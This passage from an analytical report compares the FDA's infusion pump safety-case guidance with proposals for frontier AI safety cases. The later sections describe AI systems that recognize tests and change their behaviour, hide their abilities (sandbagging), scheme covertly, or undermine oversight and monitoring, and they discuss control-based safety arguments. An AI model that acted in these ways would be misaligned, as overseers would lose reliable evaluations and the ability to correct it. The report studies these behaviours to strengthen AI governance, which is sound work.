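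Wassyng and colleagues raised a different concern, about reviewing the cases. If each company builds its own argument, the reviewer has to work out the logic afresh each time, with no fixed standard to compare it with. They preferred highly prescriptive standards for each type of product and stronger inspection, like that in civil engineering. The FDA had little spare capacity for difficult reviews, and it told the White House budget office that it had no plans to hire more reviewers to handle safety cases.

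Review times stayed about the same in the pilot, which partly answers this objection. But reviewers might have kept to their usual schedule by reading the arguments less closely, and the FDA did not report how often they caught a flawed one. A better answer is that the pump guidance already combined a prescriptive list of hazards and tests with the company's own argument. That makes review easier for a product like the infusion pump, whose failures regulators have studied for years, but nobody would yet know which hazards and tests to list for a new kind of product.

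### Whether pumps became safer

The guidance was meant to reduce recalls and adverse events, but there is no good evidence on whether it did. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases in general "poor", though they stress that such evidence is hard to get for any safety method. They think the right question is whether safety cases do more good than the same effort would do elsewhere, a comparison nobody has made for pumps.

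The FDA's own evidence comes from its inspections of pump makers, which began in November 2011 and covered all 20 that were then registered and manufacturing pumps. The FDA reported that findings had improved overall and that companies were making corrections as a result. This is encouraging, but the FDA gave no numbers, and the results are better evidence for the value of inspections than of safety cases.

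Comparing the number of recalls before and after the guidance would be misleading. The Colleague pump probably accounted for seven of the 14 Class I recalls from 2005 through 2009, and the FDA ordered it off the market in 2010. That order could have halved the number of serious recalls even if no company had written a safety case. Inspections could have raised the count, since a company that finds a defect after an inspection may have to recall the pump, and an increase in recalls could therefore reflect better enforcement.

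The numbers are also small. Suppose Class I recalls had fallen from 14 in one five-year period to seven in the next. If the underlying rate had not changed and recalls were independent, each of the 21 recalls would be equally likely to fall in either period. The probability that seven or fewer would fall in the second is

(1/2²¹) × Σ C(21, *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 7, ≈ 0.095.

So even a halving of recalls would happen by chance nearly one time in ten. One faulty pump model can cause several recalls, so real recalls are not independent, and their number varies even more by chance.

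Adverse event reports are more numerous but harder to interpret. One of the FDA's aims in 2010 was to make users more aware of pump problems, which might lead them to report more. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* that reports about medical devices had risen as technology and the market developed. A useful comparison would need the number of pumps in use or, better, the number of infusions.

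A study of the guidance's effects would need to separate pumps with a safety case from those without. The guidance applied to new and modified pumps, while hospitals kept using older ones. The study could not rely on a single starting date, because some makers were submitting cases in 2010 and others may have waited until 2014. The best design would compare similar pumps that entered the market with and without a safety case, in the same hospitals and years. Even then, any difference might exist because companies that adopted the method early were already more careful.

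A design document also cannot prevent many of the errors made with pumps. Herrero and colleagues cite a study that found errors in up to 60% of infusions, including incomplete labels, expired drugs, unused drug libraries and wrong rates. A safety case might lead to a pump that makes some of these less likely, such as skipping the drug library, but it cannot stop a hospital from using an expired drug. The 60% figure counts every kind of error, so it does not measure how often patients were harmed.

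### The guidance in 2026

As of September 2026, the FDA still listed its *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) as final guidance, and it remains a recommendation. Early in 2017, the agency proposed to renew its separate paperwork approval for safety cases in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017), still estimating 112 hours for each one. It withdrew the proposal that August because its estimate for ordinary 510(k) submissions already included this work. The FDA said in the withdrawal notice that the pump guidance still represented its current thinking, although the withdrawal alone could suggest that it had given up on safety cases.

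In June 2023, the FDA issued new guidance on software in medical devices and attached a note about it to the pump guidance. Under the note, pump makers should generally follow the new recommendations for "Enhanced" documentation, which replaced the rules for the most critical software. The note did not change the request for a safety case.

The FDA's January 2011 plan treated pumps as a first test of safety cases for the whole 510(k) program, but wider use does not appear to have followed. In the 2017 notice, the agency still tied its recommendation to infusion pumps. Makers of other devices, including those that use AI, can follow AAMI's guide voluntarily, but they would have to do more of the groundwork themselves because, as the Johner Institute observes, they have no ready-made lists of hazards and causes like the FDA's for pumps.

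## The pump guidance and safety cases for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, AI researchers began to describe in detail how safety cases might work for frontier systems. They took the idea mainly from British industry, and the FDA's pump guidance had little visible influence.

### Who cites the guidance

Much of the later work builds on two papers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) introduced the safety case as a method used in six British industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) gave nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as examples of fields that use safety cases. Neither paper names the pump guidance. The International AI Safety Report, a major review of the evidence on AI risks, uses both papers to define safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

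Both papers do cite a source that discusses the guidance, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of the six British industries with a short section on healthcare. Sujan and colleagues explain that the FDA had no experience with safety cases and so limited them to one type of device that it considered high-risk. They add that the agency had since published nothing about pump incident rates. They also write that the FDA "requires" the cases, although it only recommended them. In *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, Sujan and Habli (2021) correctly described the guidance as a recommendation and found that nobody had yet evaluated its effect on adverse events.

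*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) uses a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers as a case study for generating safety cases with AI, so the pump is a test problem rather than a regulatory precedent. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) cites the FDA's "strong recommendation", but it discusses scientific computing software.

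So the guidance was not a foundation of the frontier AI proposals. It may still be a useful precedent, because a US regulator used it to introduce assurance cases to companies and reviewers who had little experience with them.

### What the AI proposals ask for

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objectives define "safe enough". The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, much as a pump maker might limit its claim to use by trained nurses on adult wards. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an imaginary trillion-parameter model available to anyone with a free online account. Its scope allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and in the software around it. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

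Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system could not cause one given restrictions such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could do serious harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

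A pump's safety case needs only arguments like inability and control, for example that the motor cannot turn faster than a certain speed or that the software will not run a drug above 20 mL/h. Pump makers don't have to show that a pump capable of killing the patient will choose not to, but AI developers may eventually have to make that kind of argument about their systems. Clymer and colleagues think that developers can already make strong inability arguments, but that these will stop working as systems improve. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities a developer needs to rule out. The pump experience offers little help with arguments based on trustworthiness or on deference to AI advisors.

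Buhl and colleagues also list six conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases to specific rules. They did not consider pumps, so the pump column below is this report's own application of their conditions. The last column follows their reasoning about AI.

| Condition | Infusion pumps | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cannot specify adequate rules | Partly true: the FDA could list hazards and tests, but pumps range from balloons to networked devices | Likely: systems are new, varied and poorly understood |
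| Rules are slow to change | Probably true: the 2014 guidance replaced a text from 1993 | Especially harmful, because the technology changes quickly |
| Developers know much more than the regulator | Partly true: makers knew their own designs, but the FDA saw reports about every maker's pumps | Likely: AI companies have most of the expertise |
| The product poses a high risk | True, though usually to one patient at a time | Possible: experts disagree, but a high risk is hard to rule out |
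| There are few developers | True: 20 registered makers in November 2011 | Likely, at least for now |
| Developers can afford the cost | Disputed: estimates ran from $3,640 to about $374,000 per case | Likely: building these systems already takes large resources |

Frontier AI fits most of these conditions at least as well as pumps do, except that the evidence of risk was much more concrete for pumps. But the conditions only help a regulator choose between safety cases and rules. Meeting them doesn't mean a reviewer could tell a good safety case from a bad one. The first condition makes that harder, because experts who cannot say what would make a system safe will also struggle to judge a developer's argument that it is safe.

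Buhl and colleagues recognize the problem and warn decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases, but they want developers to start writing them now, partly to improve the method. They also suggest adding specific rules where regulators understand a risk well, and turning good practice from safety cases into rules for later systems of similar capability. The pump guidance combined safety cases and specific rules in a similar way, except that the FDA could list the hazards at the start.

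### Bounded use and known hazards

A pump has one main function, and its maker can test it near the limits of its intended use. But developers release frontier models for open-ended use by very large numbers of people, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a system individually. They suggest, among other things, writing safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

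An example from *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much easier it is to make a safety case for a narrow application. The AI system in the example recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, so the researchers defined a large change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. The original system recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. After the researchers gave the system information about the relative change in dose, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, its rate fell to 8%.

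A reviewer can follow this chain from the harm to the design change and the test result. The result is incomplete evidence of safety, since 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate and the comparison does not measure what would have happened to patients. But the team knew which hazard to look for and could measure it. A developer writing a case for a general-purpose model would have to identify and measure hazards in medicine, computer security, biology and many other fields.

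The FDA could also compile its list of hazards from years of adverse event reports and recalls. For frontier AI, Feakins and colleagues say it is still unclear which hazardous events a safety case should cover. They object to covering only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under that limit, a system pursuing a badly specified goal might not count as a hazard until the damage reached billions. The objection is a good one because a minor failure and a catastrophic one can have the same cause. For the same reason, pump makers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

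No list of AI hazards will be complete, so the developer also has to defend the way it searched for them. The FDA asked pump manufacturers for this in 2014 and called it a "confidence case". The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument includes a similar, separate argument about how the developer generated, reviewed and updated its hazardous scenarios. Clymer and colleagues want developers to argue that their red team, the people who look for ways to cause harm with the system, is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. That is harder to show than the completeness of a pump's hazard list, because attackers adapt to what the developer does.

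By the standard in the final pump guidance, a frontier model would also need a much fuller argument than a pump. As Chapman quotes the guidance, the argument should be "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the infusion pump", with the pump's complexity, and with how familiar the risks and the measures against them are.

### Comparison with an older system

A pump maker can compare its product with a predicate device. Buhl and colleagues include similar comparisons among the possible arguments for AI developers. They note that a common objective for self-driving cars is to be at least as safe as a human driver.

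For a frontier model, the obvious predicate is the developer's previous model. The comparison might be informative if the new model is no more capable and has the same safeguards. But a developer usually releases a new frontier model because it can do more, and the older model's record shows little about abilities it lacked. The comparison would also carry over any unnoticed fault in the older model, as it can with pumps. If the feared event is a rare catastrophe, a few years without one would be weak evidence that the older model was safe.

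### Systems that behave differently when tested

An infusion pump does not behave differently because it is being tested, though the people using it in a trial may be more careful than they would be on a ward. An AI system can recognize or infer that it is in a test and change its behavior. Buhl and colleagues warn that this could make it hard to rely on observed behavior at all. They expect safety cases to depend increasingly on knowledge of a system's internal workings, which even developers do not yet understand well.

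Clymer and colleagues describe a partial remedy for systems that hide their abilities. The developer designs safe "proxy tasks", such as answering questions related to bioweapons, that a system would have to master before it could do real damage, then trains the system on examples of people completing them. If the system still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This is stronger evidence than failure on an ordinary test, but the training might fail for other reasons, and a sufficiently advanced system might be able to resist it.

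The remedy also does not help with a system that has the ability and only pretends to behave well. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported reducing the risk of scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. But a model that recognizes the tests could score well on them and still scheme elsewhere, so the lower figure is hard to apply to ordinary use. Pump makers never faced this problem, and the FDA's guidance does not address it.

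### One in 10 million

For illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They do not propose this threshold as a standard, but it shows how far the evidence from pumps is from what a frontier AI safety case might need.

As with the 299 pump trials, a developer could in principle rely on a record without failures. To show at 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, it would need about

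ln(20) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million

system-years without such an event. The two million pumps in US healthcare facilities accumulate 30 million pump-years in 15 years. Ten frontier AI systems would need three million years. Counting every running copy of a model as a separate system would not solve the problem, because the copies share the same faults, and a method one user finds for getting around the safeguards may work on all of them.

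Clymer and colleagues give a much looser limit as an example, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over an entire deployment period. Showing that a system meets even that limit would take about 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe.

Developers therefore have to infer the risk from things they can measure. One approach is to show a margin of safety. If a model cannot carry out even a much simpler version of a cyberattack, it is probably far from carrying out a real one. The developer must still argue that the simpler task is a necessary step and that better software around the model won't close the gap. Each step relies on judgment, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive a figure as precise as 1 in 10 million from them. Buhl and colleagues themselves expect early cases to use broad objectives or capability thresholds instead.

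Pump makers also rely on judgment when they generalize from a simulated ward to a real one, but they can later check that judgment against adverse event reports, as the FDA's reviewers did. An AI developer can check some claims in a similar way, for instance by tracking how often a model actually refuses harmful requests. It cannot check the main claim this way, because that would mean waiting for a catastrophe.

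Sujan and Habli point out that industries usually adopt safety cases to prevent disasters too rare for useful statistics, whereas harmful events in healthcare are common enough to study. Pumps were therefore an unusually good opportunity to find out whether safety cases reduce harm, and a much better one than frontier AI will be. This makes the lack of an evaluation of the pump guidance more regrettable.

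### The dispute with safety engineers

The sharpest criticism of the AI proposals comes from supporters of safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name and reputation without enough of its substance. The use of safety cases in other industries is a reason to trust the AI version only if it includes what those industries do.

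Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case early in development and use it to make design decisions. They say the AI version mostly justifies releasing a system that is already built, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing.

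This describes Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment decisions, more fairly than Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the case when they plan a training run and to update it after release. The critics acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss this. The FDA's guidance is closer to the critics' view, since the agency wanted makers to write the case during design and maintain it for the life of the pump. Whether companies did so is less clear. The engineer who had to build a pump's safety case from finished design files in 2017 seems to have done what the critics object to.

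Feakins and colleagues also reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators turn safety cases into "hard standards" where appropriate. They think rigid standards undermine the flexibility that justifies using safety cases. The pump guidance is a reason to doubt this, since it set a fixed list of hazards and tests but left the form of the argument open.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore criticizing the AI version. That answers only part of the objection, because someone who has to argue for a conclusion has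 a reason to favor it at every stage, as Leveson warned about safety cases in general. But evidence alone is not enough, as the first pump submissions showed. Reviewers could not see how the companies got from their tests to their conclusions.

The BIG argument is a more constructive response from some of the same group, including Habli. Its central idea is that a model does not cause harm on its own, so the model's safety case should be part of a larger one covering the product, the people using it and the ethical trade-offs. In one example, the researchers use a detailed model of how intensive care staff give intravenous infusions. In an emergency, a nurse may have to give a drug before a doctor has written the prescription. An AI system that required an electronic prescription before the drug was given would follow the official procedure but could delay treatment.

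This fits the FDA's view that the "infusion pump system" includes the user and the surroundings. But a frontier developer does not know every setting in which people will use its model. Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behavior during testing or undermining oversight, are a concern in any setting. They want developers to show that models do not behave in these ways, then assess the remaining risk once they know how the model will be used. That division seems sensible, though showing that a model does not behave in these ways still depends on tests it might recognize.

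### Reviewers and the power to refuse

The FDA lacked experience in judging safety cases, even though it was an established regulator with product reviewers, factory inspectors and the power to withhold clearance. The English agency that asked for safety cases for health software had the same problem, according to Sujan and colleagues. It hired safety engineers from other industries and trained manufacturers and healthcare providers. An AI regulator would need people who understand both safety arguments and frontier models, and Buhl and colleagues expect it would have to pay unusually high salaries to attract them.

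Other American organizations have shown that they can use safety cases. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published its approach to building one, and NASA has included the method in its guidance on system safety. But a company or agency that checks its own work has a different task from an outside regulator. Sujan and colleagues cite Steinzor's 2011 argument that the US petrochemical industry should not adopt the British safety case regime because the industry's regulator lacked the resources. They also observe that civil aviation has extremely low accident rates even though aircraft certification does not require safety cases.

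Calls for an "FDA for AI" usually refer to the power to keep a system off the market. The FDA had this power over infusion pumps, but its pump guidance only recommended safety cases. Buhl and colleagues describe a stronger model from industries such as nuclear power, in which the regulator must accept the safety case before granting a licence. They also describe a weaker one, in which AI developers would have to submit safety cases but the regulator could not block a release.

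The argument for letting a regulator refuse approval is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that expects to release its system anyway has less reason to fix a weak safety case. Sujan and Habli cite an Australian report whose conditions for success include a legal requirement to make the case to the regulator and a regulator that is competent and independent. However, reviewers who depend on companies for their information may be too lenient, and inconsistent decisions could burden developers without making anyone safer. Buhl and colleagues see non-binding review as a possible interim step, since reviewers could gain experience before they had to make binding decisions. The FDA's reviewers had no such practice period, because the submissions in its pilot were real applications to sell pumps.

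Clymer and colleagues also borrow the FDA's advisory committees, in which outside experts discuss a product, often in public, and then vote. They want a third party to write a "risk case" against the AI system, so that evaluators hear both sides as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that using both would fail. An independent opponent would directly counter a developer's bias toward its own conclusion, and public discussion would let other developers learn from the result. Pump makers had neither, since the FDA reviewed their safety cases in confidence.
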